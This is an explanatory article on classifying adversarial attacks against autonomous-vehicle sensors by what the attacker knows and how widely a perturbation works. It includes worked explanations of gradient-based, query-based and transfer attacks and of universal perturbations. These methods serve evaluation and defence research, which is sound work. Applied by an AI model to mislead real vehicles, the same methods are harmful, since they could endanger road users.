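# Classifying attacks on autonomous-vehicle sensing by attacker knowledge and data dependence

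## What is being classified, and where the scheme comes from

An autonomous vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes according to what its software infers from sensor signals. An attack on its sensing is a deliberate change to those signals, or to the surroundings they come from, that leads the software to infer something false. Researchers have published many such attacks, and their methods differ widely. One shines a light into a camera, another transmits false satellite signals, and a third fixes a printed pattern to a stop sign. They can still be compared by how much the attacker has to know about the system, and by whether the attack works on one particular input, on every input of one class (any stop sign, say), or on any input the sensor might receive.

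The scheme classifies attacks by attacker knowledge as white-box (the attacker knows the system fully), grey-box (knows part of it) or black-box (knows nothing of its internals and at most observes outputs). It classifies them by data dependence as data-specific, class-universal or data-agnostic, though many papers call data-agnostic attacks "universal". *Towards Robust Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Modas, Sanchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2020) applies both sets of labels to sixteen published works on ultrasonic sensors, radar, satellite navigation, LiDAR and cameras.

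### From sensor to steering

Ultrasonic sensors, LiDAR and radar all emit a signal and measure its reflection. An ultrasonic sensor emits sound above the range of human hearing and times the echo. Vargas, Alsweiss and colleagues (2021), in *An Overview of Autonomous Vehicles Sensors and Their Vulnerability to Weather Conditions*, explain that the distance is half the travel time multiplied by the speed of sound, about 340 metres per second. These sensors work within a few metres and are used mainly for parking. LiDAR calculates distance the same way from infrared laser pulses and produces a point cloud, a set of three-dimensional coordinates with one point for each reflection. Automotive radar usually transmits a continuous radio wave of changing frequency. The difference in frequency between the outgoing and returning waves gives the distance, and the Doppler shift gives relative speed directly.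 According to Viktor and Kiss (2026), in *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, radar works well in rain and fog but resolves less spatial detail than a camera or LiDAR.

Satellite-navigation receivers and ordinary cameras receive signals but do not emit them. A GPS receiver calculates its distance to at least four satellites and uses those distances to work out its position, typically to within metres, which is too coarse to tell one lane from the next. A camera records light as a grid of pixel values, which makes it well suited to reading signs and lane markings, though a single-lens camera does not measure depth directly.

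Few vehicles carry the same set of sensors. The sixth-generation system that the robotaxi company Waymo (2024) described has 13 cameras, 4 LiDAR units and 6 radars. Tesla, by contrast, began to build cars without a front radar and then dropped ultrasonic sensors too, as Electrek's *Tesla announces it’s moving away from ultrasonic sensors* (2022) reported. An attack on ultrasonic sensors is no threat to a car without them, however the attack is classified.

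Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), divide the software behind the sensors into perception, planning and control stages. Perception turns raw data into a description of the scene, often with a neural network that draws boxes around objects and gives each a class and a confidence score. Planning works out where the vehicle is, predicts how others will move and chooses a path. Control issues the steering, acceleration and braking commands. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so a phantom obstacle in perception can end in hard braking. The error may not get that far, because most designs also use sensor fusion, which combines several sensors into one estimate, either by joining their raw data or by reconciling their separate detections. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in a different survey with the same short title, point out that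 a sensor error causes harm only if it survives fusion and every later stage.

### What counts as an attack

Modas and colleagues give a formal definition. A perturbation $v$ is adversarial if

$$f_m(g_v(x)) \neq f_m(x), \quad \text{subject to} \quad D(g_v(x), x) < \epsilon \quad \text{and} \quad g_v(x) \in \Phi.$$

Here $m$ is the sensor type and $x$ is one signal of that type, such as a single camera image. The system $f_m$, such as a classifier or a detector, makes a decision from the signal. The function $g_v$ applies the perturbation $v$ to $x$. In the simplest case $g_v(x) = x + v$, but $g_v$ may be any function, including one that transforms the signal. $D$ measures how far the altered signal is from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the limit on that distance. $\Phi$ is the set of legitimate signals, which excludes, for example, an image with pixel values that no camera could output.

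Suppose $x$ is a picture of a clean stop sign and $f_m(x)$ is "stop sign". Someone puts a sticker on the sign, the camera now delivers $g_v(x)$, and the classifier outputs "speed limit". The inequality holds because the output changed, but it doesn't test whether either output is correct. If the classifier had misread the clean sign, a sticker that happened to correct the mistake would also satisfy the inequality. A sensible success rate therefore starts from inputs that the system classifies correctly without the attack. One test of a person-hiding patch in the survey used images in which the detector had found every person beforehand.

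The distortion limit is harder to apply. Modas and colleagues explain it as a requirement that the attack should not considerably change or destroy the information in the signal. It is usually enforced by capping the size of the difference, $\|g_v(x) - x\|_p < \epsilon$, where $p$ specifies how size is measured. This suits faint changes to pixels, but not a light that overexposes a camera until nothing is visible, or noise that drowns out every returning echo. The survey classifies attacks of both kinds, though a strict reading of the definition would exclude them. In practice, the rest of the definition determines what counts as an attack, and the distortion limit is best treated as a condition on the subtler attacks only.

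The definition also covers one signal at a time, whereas a vehicle receives a stream. *AD$^2$* (2026) studies end-to-end driving systems, which map sensor input to control commands without the usual separate stages. It defines an attack over a whole sequence of inputs and judges it by whether the resulting commands disrupt safe driving. An attack can therefore meet the 2020 definition on a single frame without meeting this one.

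### Physical and on-signal attacks

The formula does not specify where the change is introduced. A physical attack changes the surroundings, or the signal on its way to the sensor, without access to the vehicle's computers. An on-signal attack alters the data after the sensor has captured it. Modas and colleagues include only physical attacks, because an on-signal attack requires complete access to the system and the captured signal, which they consider a cybersecurity issue. Researchers have mostly used on-signal attacks to test and improve models.

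The exclusion is reasonable but easy to misapply, because many physical attacks start as on-signal calculations. The attacker alters images on their own computer, finds a pattern that misleads a model, and prints it. The label depends on where the perturbation would enter the victim's vehicle, regardless of where it was computed. A physical attack also has to survive changes in viewing angle, distance and light that an on-signal attack never meets. If a paper proposes a physical patch but tests it only by pasting it into stored images, a careful classification records both that the attack is physical and that the test was on-signal.

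Later work describes the boundary in slightly different terms. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey that covers more than cars, divides attacks on vision into digital and physical ones. *AD$^2$* distinguishes digital attacks, physical attacks that alter objects, and "physics-based" attacks that exploit sensor hardware through sound or electromagnetic interference. Under the 2020 scheme, the last two are both physical because neither requires access to the vehicle's computers.

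### The columns of the survey's table

The survey's comparison table has one row per attack and sensor. Its columns list the sensor, the reference and then the means of attack, which can be a device, an object or a patch. A device, such as a laser pointer, emits a signal at the sensor. An object is something shaped or altered in the scene, such as a doctored traffic sign. A patch is a printed pattern fixed to a surface. The survey classes patches as a subcategory of objects, and two of the works are ticked in both columns.

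The goal column has four values. An attack may hide a real object (a false negative), add one that does not exist (a false positive), make the system misclassify an object it detects, or counterfeit a signal. Counterfeiting means imitating the genuine signal closely enough that the sensor takes a wrong measurement, as when a false GPS signal shifts the computed position. In its general description, the survey pairs hiding with jamming, which drowns out a true signal, and adding with spoofing, which feeds in a false one. The pairing does not always hold. The survey's discussion of LiDAR includes spoofing that makes a real object appear to lie beyond the sensor's range, so that the vehicle no longer treats it as an obstacle. Because spoofing can also hide objects, technique and effect deserve separate entries.

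The next columns give data dependence and attacker knowledge. The last column, evaluation, records whether the attack was tested physically and whether the setting was relevant to autonomous vehicles. It does not record the car's speed or its distance from the sign. The survey's text reports attack success rates, defined as the percentage of adversarial examples that mislead the system. These rates are hard to compare when the unit is not given, because an "example" may be a frame, an image or an object.

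### Knowledge and data dependence are separate questions

The two central labels combine into nine cells:

| | Data-specific (one input) | Class-universal (any input of one class) | Data-agnostic (any input of a sensor type) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **White-box** (full knowledge) | | | |
| **Grey-box** (partial knowledge) | | | |
| **Black-box** (no inside knowledge) | | | |

The rows classify attacks by what the attacker had to know while preparing them, and the columns by how widely the finished perturbation works. An attack's row does not determine its column, or vice versa. An attacker who knows every parameter of a model can compute a perturbation for one image or look for a single perturbation that works on most images. An attacker who knows nothing about the system's internals can jam an ultrasonic sensor with sound, regardless of the echoes it was about to receive, or search by trial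 and error for a shape that LiDAR software fails to detect. In the survey, one 2019 work on LiDAR falls into two cells because it includes a black-box, data-specific method and a white-box, data-agnostic one.

The rows and columns also have different histories. The knowledge labels come from the security evaluation of learned models and predate the attacks on cars. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attempts to mislead such models, back to work on spam filters in 2004, a decade before the better-known results on image recognition. That work showed that changing a few words could get a spam message past a simple filter while keeping it readable. Evaluating a defence against such an attacker requires stating what the attacker knows. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) listed five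 components an attacker might know, including the training set and the learning algorithm. *Wild Patterns* uses four: the training data, the features the model takes from its input, the learning algorithm with the objective it minimises, and the trained parameters.

Biggio and Roli equate perfect, limited and zero knowledge with white-, grey- and black-box attacks. White-box tests are useful even where no real attacker would know so much, because they estimate the worst case. Biggio and Roli are sceptical of the word "zero", since an attacker on an image classifier knows at least what task it performs and that its inputs are pixels.

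Their framework treats the attacker's goal and capability separately from knowledge, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) still arranges its taxonomy by goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge, along with the stage of a system's life at which the attack occurs. The term "targeted", which describes a goal, can be confused with data dependence. Biggio and Roli call an attack targeted if the attacker wants errors on a particular set of inputs, and they note that others use the word for an attacker who wants a particular wrong answer. Modas and colleagues use it in the second sense. A perturbation that makes any stop sign register as a person is targeted in that sense but also class-universal, so the word "targeted" in a paper's title is not evidence that the attack is data-specific.

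The data-dependence axis goes back to *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016), which shares an author, Pascal Frossard, with the 2020 survey. Earlier methods computed a separate perturbation for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found single, nearly invisible perturbations that changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 images, depending on the network. When they tested each perturbation on five other networks, the rates fell to between 39.2% and 74.0%, still high enough that they called the perturbations "doubly universal".

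That phrase covers both working across images, which is a matter of data dependence, and working across networks, which is transferability. Transferability bears on attacker knowledge because an attacker can prepare a transferable attack on a model they have, called a surrogate, and use it against a model they know nothing about. Modas and colleagues mix the two when they describe transferability as a strong property of data-agnostic and class-universal perturbations, but later in the same survey they find that attacks with objects and patches generally transfer poorly to unknown models. The fall in the 2016 figures is already a reason for caution about transferability. Those figures also come from changes to stored images, so they do not show how well a printed pattern would work on a road.

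### The order of work

Both labels depend on what one takes the target to be, so that has to come first.

1. **Find what is attacked.** It may be the sensor hardware, a learned model that interprets its data, or the vehicle as a whole. *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a paper on pedestrians who together mislead a car, distinguishes model-level from system-level knowledge. White-box access to a model covers its code and training data, while white-box access to the system also covers hardware specifications, the remaining source code and the simulators. An attacker who has the detector and nothing else is white-box by the narrower measure and grey-box by the wider one.
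2. **Assign knowledge**, relative to that target and to what the attacker needed in order to prepare the attack.
3. **Assign data dependence**, from the range of inputs on which the authors showed the attack to work.
4. **Record the conditions of the test.** Modas and colleagues observe that the effectiveness of device attacks depends on vehicle speed, the range of the attack and the precision of the device, and their table has a column for none of these. Zhang and colleagues offer two scales that help: precision, meaning how closely the attacker controls the error, and continuity, meaning how reliably the error recurs over consecutive frames. The unit of the success rate belongs here too, as does whether the test took place in simulation, indoors or on a moving vehicle.

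## How to decide what the attacker knows

In the survey by Modas and colleagues, a white-box attacker has complete knowledge of the system, including its architecture (how a network's layers fit together), its parameters (the numbers a network learns in training) and, if the system is a learned model, its training data. A black-box attacker has access only to the system's output. The survey's two example grey-box attackers both know the architecture but not the parameters, and one also knows the training data.

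Papers do not always state which of these they assume. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, classified 21 papers and often had to infer the attacker's assumed knowledge from the description of the algorithm. That is a workable method, because an algorithm cannot use information that the attacker lacks. For an attack on a learned model, four questions usually settle the label:

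- Did the researchers compute gradients of the target model? A gradient gives the rate at which a result changes with each input value, and computing it exactly takes the architecture and every parameter. If they did, the attack is white-box towards that model.
- Did they observe the target's outputs while preparing the attack? If so, did they see confidence scores or only final decisions?
- Did they prepare the attack on a surrogate instead of the target?
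- Whose data did the surrogate learn from? If it learned from the target's own training set, the attacker knew part of the system.

Published definitions differ on whether a white-box attacker must know the training data. NIST gives the example of a grey-box attacker who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data. Khan, Islam and Hasan describe full knowledge as architecture, parameters and gradients, and don't mention training data. Someone who downloads a trained detector without its training data and computes its gradients is therefore grey-box for NIST and white-box for Khan, Islam and Hasan. The gradients are exact under both definitions, so the most informative entry is probably "white-box, training data unknown".

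### How access becomes an attack

With full access, an attacker can calculate which changes to the input will do damage. The usual tool is a loss, a number $L$ that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer $y$. In the notation of the previous section, the attacker repeats the update

$$v \leftarrow \Pi\Big(v + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_v L(f_m(g_v(x)),\, y)\big)\Big).$$

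The gradient $\nabla_v L$ shows, for each value in the perturbation $v$, whether increasing it would increase the loss. The attacker moves every value by a small step $\alpha$ in the direction that increases the loss, and $\Pi$ trims the result back to the permitted size. This is projected gradient descent, one of the standard white-box methods in NIST's taxonomy. An attacker who wants a specific wrong answer lowers the loss for that answer instead.

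An attacker with full knowledge may still lack a usable gradient. Every step between the perturbation and the output has to respond smoothly to small changes, and the steps of a real sensor often don't. One attack in the 2020 survey used an object shaped so that LiDAR software would miss it. Working backwards from the detector's output to that shape required a simulated LiDAR with smooth behaviour and a smooth substitute for one of the software's processing steps.

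Without the parameters, an attacker who sees confidence scores can estimate the gradient by trial. They change the perturbation slightly in some direction $u$, look at the new score, and calculate

$$\frac{L(v + hu) - L(v)}{h},$$

where $h$ is the size of the change and $L(v)$ is short for the loss with perturbation $v$ applied. The result approximates the slope of the loss in that direction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, so testing them one at a time would take at least that many queries for a single step. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, describe how later methods cut the cost, either by choosing random directions more cleverly or by dropping gradient estimates altogether and searching at random among a small family of patterns.

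Final decisions carry much less information than scores. Suppose a detector's confidence in a stop sign drops from 0.92 to 0.90 when an attacker slightly darkens a sticker. An attacker who sees the scores knows to keep darkening it, but one who sees only the label "stop sign" learns nothing from the trial. Attacks that rely on decisions alone therefore tend to start from an input that the model already gets wrong and move it gradually towards the original, keeping only the steps that preserve the mistake. NIST names the Boundary Attack, which takes a random walk along the border between two answers, as the first of these.

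In a transfer attack, the attacker runs a gradient method on a surrogate model and does not use the target until the end. The attack works to the extent that the two models make the same mistakes, and several studies that NIST cites found that different models learn overlapping decision boundaries. But success on the surrogate is poor evidence of success on the target. When Suya and colleagues ran such attacks, the success rate on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, even where the rate on the target was low.

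Attackers can also combine these methods. They may send inputs to the target, record its outputs and train a surrogate on them, or use a surrogate to find a promising starting point and then refine it with queries. Suya and colleagues call these hybrid attacks.

### How much "black-box" covers

Papers may call any method that doesn't use the target's gradients "black-box", although these methods require very different things of an attacker. NIST defines black-box knowledge as minimal or none, possibly with query access. It separates score-based from decision-based attacks and puts transfer attacks in their own category. Suya and colleagues make finer distinctions, sorting 164 attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target, how much detail the target returns, how closely the attacker's data resembles the target's training data, and whether the attacker has enough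 data to train a good model.

Their categories give 24 combinations, half of them empty. They found no published attack that assumed the attacker has plenty of data with little or no resemblance to the target's. They consider this perhaps the most relevant situation in practice, since an attacker can gather many road images from the internet but is unlikely to have the carmaker's own. The largest group of transfer attacks uses a surrogate trained on the same kind of data as the target. These attacks may work partly because of that shared data, which the label "black-box" does not indicate.

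The detail of the feedback matters at least as much. For targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong answer, Suya and colleagues put the success rate after 10,000 queries at 20% for the best decision-only attack and near-perfect for attacks with full scores. Untargeted attacks are easier, which may be why NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Anyone comparing the success rates of two black-box attacks therefore has to check what feedback each attacker received and whether each attack was targeted.

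Suya and colleagues show how misleading it can be to compare attacks that rely on different knowledge. An earlier paper had proposed a method that uses surrogates and compared it with the Square Attack, a random search that uses none. The new method needed 1,242 queries on average, and the Square Attack needed 2,317. Suya and colleagues then gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates. It attacked the surrogates first and queried the target only for images on which the transfer had failed. Its average fell to 117 queries and every attack succeeded, so most of the new method's apparent advantage had come from its extra knowledge.

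More information does not always make an attack stronger. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to use only the top answer's confidence score, and an existing attack that used no scores mostly did better. Researchers had done little work on the top-score setting, and the available methods made poor use of the score. A knowledge label records what information the attacker could use, which is only loosely related to how well the attack performs.

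Suya and colleagues allow a black-box attacker to know something about the architecture, the training process and the training data. This also conflicts with the 2020 survey, in which Modas and colleagues define an attacker with the target's architecture and training data as grey-box. A paper may be right to call its attack black-box by its own field's convention, but the attack may still need a different label in the survey's table.

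Most of this research assumes an online service that accepts an image and returns an answer. With a car, an attacker at the roadside has to stage a scene, wait for the car to pass and judge from its behaviour what it perceived. Each query takes a lot of effort and gives very coarse feedback, so ten thousand such trials are hard to imagine. Someone who owns the same model of car, or its camera unit, is better placed. Suya and colleagues describe an attacker who has the target on their own hardware with the parameters encrypted, and who can therefore query it as often as they like without seeing the parameters. A classification of attacks on vehicles should therefore note where the queries took place when it labels an attack "black-box with queries".

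### The model, the vehicle and the sensor

So far the target has been a single learned model. In a car, that model runs alongside other software and depends on a sensor, and an attacker may know one of these well and the others not at all. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues therefore label the attacker's knowledge of the model and of the whole system separately. They define white-box knowledge of each in much the same way as *Dynamic Deception*. A model-level black-box attacker has access only to the model's inputs and outputs. A system-level black-box attacker sees what enters the sensors and the resulting steering and braking. A system-level grey-box attacker has, for example, the code of some components. The scheme has no grey-box category for the model, so an attacker with the right architecture but the wrong parameters has no obvious place in it.

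Most of the 21 papers assume the attacker has white-box knowledge of the model but black-box knowledge of the system. Sato and colleagues, for instance, designed patches that looked like dirt on the road to mislead a lane-keeping network. In this kind of attack, the attacker is assumed to know everything about the network but nothing about the software that acts on its output. Labelling the whole attack "white-box" would exaggerate what the attacker knows about the car, while labelling it "grey-box" would hide their complete knowledge of the network.

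Four of the 21 papers use black-box knowledge of the model. Nassi and colleagues projected images of people and traffic signs onto roads and other flat surfaces, and Boloor and colleagues painted misleading lines at junctions and bends in a simulator. In principle, neither attack needs a gradient, because almost any detector would classify a projected figure as a pedestrian, and an attacker can vary painted lines by trial and error. The black-box label is less obvious for a study by Piazzesi and colleagues, who altered the weights of a trained driving agent. The label makes sense only if being able to change the weights counts as a capability, separate from knowing what they do.

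The proportions shouldn't be taken as typical of the whole field, because Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started from 9,748 search results and kept only attacks on a learned component that led to a failure of the vehicle, leaving out those that only make a sensor malfunction. Their reviewers also disagreed at first about attacker knowledge more than about almost any other category.

Those omitted attacks are the reason for a third object, the sensor hardware. The relevant knowledge is the frequency a radar transmits on, the wavelength of a LiDAR's laser, or how a camera adjusts its exposure. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues place hardware specifications within system knowledge, which works for the papers they chose. But an attacker using a device may need to understand only the hardware, so it deserves its own entry.

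Without that entry, readers can easily misread statements about whole groups of attacks. Khan, Islam and Hasan conclude that black-box attacks are largely confined to cameras, while attacks on LiDAR and radar rely on white-box assumptions. But they define white-box by knowledge of a model's architecture, parameters and gradients. An attacker who transmits false radar reflections has to know the radar's waveform, which that definition doesn't cover. Some LiDAR attacks use a detector's gradients, so the white-box label fits them. For the other LiDAR and radar attacks, the label seems to reflect how specialised the hardware knowledge is.

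### Public specifications and missing models

Satellite-navigation spoofing is the clearest example of a poorly justified label. Modas and colleagues call such attacks usually white-box because the attacker must know how the transmitters and receivers work. But the US government publishes the specification of the civilian GPS signal, which manufacturers need to build receivers. An attacker can learn a great deal from it without privileged access.

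However, the survey labels certain LiDAR spoofing and relay attacks grey-box, while noting that they assume publicly known technical specifications and datasheets. So two kinds of attack based on public documents receive different labels, and the survey gives no rule that explains the difference.

Calling GPS spoofing "white-box" is defensible if the label refers to how much the attacker must know, but misleading if readers take it to mean how hard that knowledge is to obtain. The survey encourages the second reading when it describes white- and grey-box settings as unrealistic because an attacker might not have such knowledge. That objection is weak for civilian GPS, since anybody can have the knowledge.

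The published specification also doesn't give the attacker complete knowledge of the target. It describes the signal but not the victim receiver's software, any spoofing checks the receiver performs, or how the car combines GPS with its other sensors. A replay attack, which records genuine signals and retransmits them after a delay, can require even less knowledge because the attacker doesn't have to construct the signal. The survey still labels its replay attack white-box. It would be fairer to record that the attacker relies on a public signal specification, and to list separately what, if anything, they know about the receiver and the vehicle.

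The survey labels ultrasonic jamming black-box, but the attack drowns out echoes before any learned model could interpret them, and the system may not contain such a model. "Access only to the output" also describes this attacker poorly, because a jammer doesn't need to observe any output. The attacker does need to know roughly the sensor's operating frequency, which is knowledge about the hardware.

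In the same piece of research, an attack on radar counts as grey-box because the attacker used a signal analyser to find the frequency of a known radar. It is hard to see why knowing one frequency makes an attack grey-box and knowing the other leaves it black-box. One could even argue that a radar's transmissions are part of its output, so a black-box attacker could measure them. The survey's table is similarly inconsistent about camera blinding. It marks one study that shone light into cameras as grey-box and another, with similar settings, as black-box.

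For jamming, the model entry should read "not applicable". "Black-box" would suggest that the attacker succeeded despite not knowing the model, but the attack never depended on one. The hardware entry can state which fact about the hardware the attacker used and where it came from.

### Whether white-box tests are realistic

Modas and colleagues object that attackers may not fully know the sensors or the models, and would like to see more black-box attacks that also work when the viewing angle and light change. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues likewise consider the attacks in the four papers that assume black-box knowledge of the model more feasible in the real world. The point is strong for commercial cars, because manufacturers have good reason to keep their perception networks secret, and someone with a printed patch has no obvious way to obtain the parameters.

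Biggio and Roli defended white-box testing on the grounds that it estimates the worst case, and NIST adds that it helps to evaluate possible protections. A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can by ignoring the additional information, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box one. A protection that withstands the best white-box attack should also withstand attackers who know less.

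Secrecy also matters, because a model that is safe only while its parameters are unknown stops being safe when they leak, and the carmaker may not notice the leak. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues accept that white-box attacks become more plausible if the model leaks or if the attacker has a surrogate that closely resembles it. Some driving software was never secret. Anyone can download openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, so full knowledge is an ordinary assumption for an attack on it.

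The worst-case argument holds for the best possible white-box attack, which may not be the one that researchers ran. Some defences make a model's gradients useless to an attacker but leave the model just as vulnerable, so a gradient-based attack fails where a gradient-free one might succeed. This effect, called gradient masking, gives a false sense of robustness, so Modas and colleagues recommend also testing with gradient-free black-box attacks. NIST points to a history of published defences that passed weak tests and then failed against stronger attacks. Its definition of white-box knowledge therefore includes attackers who know about the defence and adapt to it.

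On balance, the objection that white-box attacks are unrealistic is right about successful attacks but much weaker for failed ones. A successful white-box attack proves that the model has a weakness, but not that an attacker without inside knowledge could find it. If a strong white-box attack fails even when tailored to the defence, that is useful evidence that a less informed attacker would fail too. Someone who wants to know which published attacks threaten cars today should give more weight to a modest success rate from a black-box attack that needs few queries than to a higher rate from an attack that uses the model's gradients.

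### Assigning the label

1. List the objects that the attack depends on: the learned model, the rest of the vehicle's system and the sensor hardware. Mark any that play no part as "not applicable".
2. For the model, find out what information the attack's computation used, and read the label from the table below.
3. For the rest of the vehicle, note any code, fusion rules or physical limits that the attacker had to know. Braking limits and the mounting position of the camera belong here, because an attack may need them to turn a wrong detection into a crash.
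4. For the hardware, write down each fact the attacker needed and whether it came from a public document, a measurement from outside or a confidential source.
5. Give each tested target its own label. If a table has room for only one, use the label for the object that the attack mainly exploits and name that object.

| What the attack on the model used | Label under the 2020 definitions | Detail to add |
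|---|---|---|
| Gradients of the target itself | White-box | Whether the training data was known |
| A surrogate with the target's architecture or training data | Grey-box | Which of the two they shared |
| The target's scores or decisions, with no inside knowledge | Black-box | Type of feedback and number of queries |
| A surrogate trained on the target's answers | Black-box | Number of queries and source of the inputs |
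| A surrogate with a different architecture and unrelated data, and no queries | Black-box | Transfer only |

An attacker's position does not determine what the attacker knows, so an attacker who never touches the car is not necessarily black-box. Most of the attacks that Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe as coming from outside, through the surroundings or the sensors, assume white-box knowledge of the model.

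The word "gradient" in a paper's method section can also mislead, because almost every transfer attack computes gradients, but on a surrogate model. The classification depends on which model the gradients came from. Researchers who test a model on their own computers have complete access to it, but their attack isn't white-box if the algorithm used only the model's scores.

A less visible mistake is in how researchers choose which results to report. For example, they might prepare twenty patches on a surrogate, try all of them on the target and report the one that worked best. A real attacker could make that choice only with feedback from the target, so the reported success rate is for an attack with queries, even if the paper describes pure transfer.

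Finally, one label is often applied to several results when it fits only some of them. Modas and colleagues label an attack that hides stop signs from a detector as white-box, which is correct for the model the researchers used to compute it. The researchers also tested the altered signs on a second model, and that result should have a separate entry as a transfer attack.

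## How to decide whether an attack depends on particular data

The data-dependence label is data-specific if a finished perturbation works on a single signal, class-universal if the same perturbation works on any signal of one class, and data-agnostic if it works on any signal of a sensor type.

The examples in the survey by Modas and colleagues don't fit these definitions neatly. The survey illustrates "data-specific" with a specific stop sign, but a camera takes many images of a stop sign as the car approaches, and the formal definition treats each image as a separate signal. Its example of a data-agnostic attack is a single perturbation for any street sign, though street signs are a small part of what a camera records. The survey later labels the work it cites for that example class-universal. Anyone classifying an attack therefore has to find out which set of inputs it is meant to cover.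 How the attacker computes the perturbation usually shows the intended set, and the tests show whether the perturbation works across it.

### Three objectives

For a learned model, the three labels correspond to three versions of the attacker's problem of maximising the loss $L$ within a size limit.

| Label | What the attacker maximises | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Data-specific | $L(f_m(g_v(x)),\, y)$ | One input $x$ |
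| Class-universal | $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{X}_c}\big[L(f_m(g_v(x)),\, c)\big]$ | Inputs of class $c$ |
| Data-agnostic | $\mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \mathcal{X}}\big[L(f_m(g_v(x)),\, y)\big]$ | All inputs of the sensor type |

$\mathbb{E}$ is an average, $\mathcal{X}$ is the distribution of inputs the sensor might receive, and $\mathcal{X}_c$ is the part of that distribution belonging to class $c$. A data-specific attacker has to solve the problem again for each new input, while a class-universal or data-agnostic attacker solves it once and reuses the result. Because the second kind of attacker can't average over every possible camera image, they average over a sample and hope that the perturbation also works on the rest.

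A high average doesn't mean that the perturbation works every time. Modas and colleagues define data-agnostic perturbations as applying to any signal, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues required success only on "most" images. They set two conditions:

$$\|v\|_p \leq \xi \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{P}_{x \sim \mu}\big(\hat{k}(x+v) \neq \hat{k}(x)\big) \geq 1 - \delta.$$

Here $\hat{k}(x)$ is the label that the classifier gives to image $x$, and $\mu$ is the distribution of natural images. The first condition limits the size of the perturbation to $\xi$. The second allows it to fail on a share $\delta$ of the images, so $\delta = 0.2$ means that at least 80% of labels must change. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) instead uses $\delta$ for the required success rate, so 0.2 would mean that only 20% of labels must change. Neither definition specifies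 how high the success rate must be for a perturbation to count as "universal", so the label means little without the success rate and the size limit.

### How one perturbation can cover many images

The method of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues starts with $v = 0$ and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the current $v$ already changes an image's label, the method moves on to the next image. If not, it calculates the smallest extra change $\Delta v_i$ that would carry the image $x_i + v$ across the boundary between two labels, and updates

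$$v \leftarrow \mathcal{P}(v + \Delta v_i),$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ trims the result back to the permitted size. A later update can undo the effect on an earlier image, so the method makes several passes. It stops when the share of changed labels in the set exceeds $1 - \delta$.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed each perturbation on 10,000 images and measured the success rates reported earlier on different images. The rates on the two sets differed by less than two percentage points. When computed on only 500 images, a perturbation for the network GoogLeNet changed the labels of more than 30% of the unseen images. The images came from 1,000 classes, so the 500 included no example of at least half of them.

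Two comparisons showed that the averaging helped. On one network, the universal perturbation changed 85% of labels, while random noise of the same overall size changed 10%. A perturbation computed for a single randomly chosen image also changed far fewer labels than the universal one when added to other images. Most images whose labels changed received one of a few "dominant" labels, although the method did not target any particular label.

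Some later methods need even less data. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes one that generates universal perturbations "independent of data". This phrase refers to what the attacker needs to compute the perturbation, so it belongs under attacker knowledge. It is easily confused with "data-agnostic", which refers to the inputs on which the perturbation works. The 2016 perturbations were data-agnostic even though computing them took thousands of images.

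### The price of sharing a perturbation

A small example shows why a shared perturbation usually has to be larger. Suppose a classifier receives inputs with two values each and sorts them into two classes by the sign of the score

$$s(x) = 3x_1 + 4x_2 + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant. The weights $w = (3, 4)$ have length $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so an input's distance from the boundary is the size of its score divided by 5. Three inputs of the positive class have scores of 1, 2 and 4, which puts them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 from the boundary.

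The shortest way across the boundary is directly against $w$ for all three inputs. A shared shift of 0.81 in that direction lowers every score by 4.05 and flips all three. The shift has to be large enough to flip the hardest input, so it changes the first two more than necessary. Separate shifts of just over 0.2 and 0.4 would have flipped those. If the size limit were 0.5, the shared shift would lower each score by 2.5 and flip two of the three inputs, a success rate of 67%.

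The same shift makes inputs of the other class harder to flip. An input with a score of −1 moves from 0.2 to 1.01 away from the boundary. Any shift changes every score by the same amount in the same direction, so a class-universal perturbation exists for each class, but no single shift works on both. An attacker has more options against a network with many classes, since one shift may move images from many classes into the region of another. The dominant labels in the 2016 results are consistent with this.

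Now take two inputs that each lie 0.4 from their nearest boundary, with the two boundaries at right angles. The first input has to move 0.4 to the right and the second 0.4 upwards. A shared shift must do both, so its length is

$$\sqrt{0.4^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.57,$$

about 41% more than either input needs alone. For $n$ inputs whose boundaries are all at right angles to one another, the length is $0.4\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred inputs would need a shift ten times as large as one input needs. The price of universality depends on how well the boundaries line up. If they are parallel and the inputs lie on the same side, only the farthest input matters. If two inputs have to move in opposite directions, as in the linear classifier, no shared shift will do.

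Universal perturbations were surprisingly small in the networks that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied. They reasoned that if the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated directions, a universal perturbation would have to be about as large as random noise with the same effect. That noise had a length of about 20,000, but their perturbation had a length of only 2,000. They then recorded the direction of the shortest path across the boundary for many images and found that most of these directions lay within a small part of the space of possible directions. A random perturbation confined to the 100 main directions changed the labels of nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for unconfined noise.

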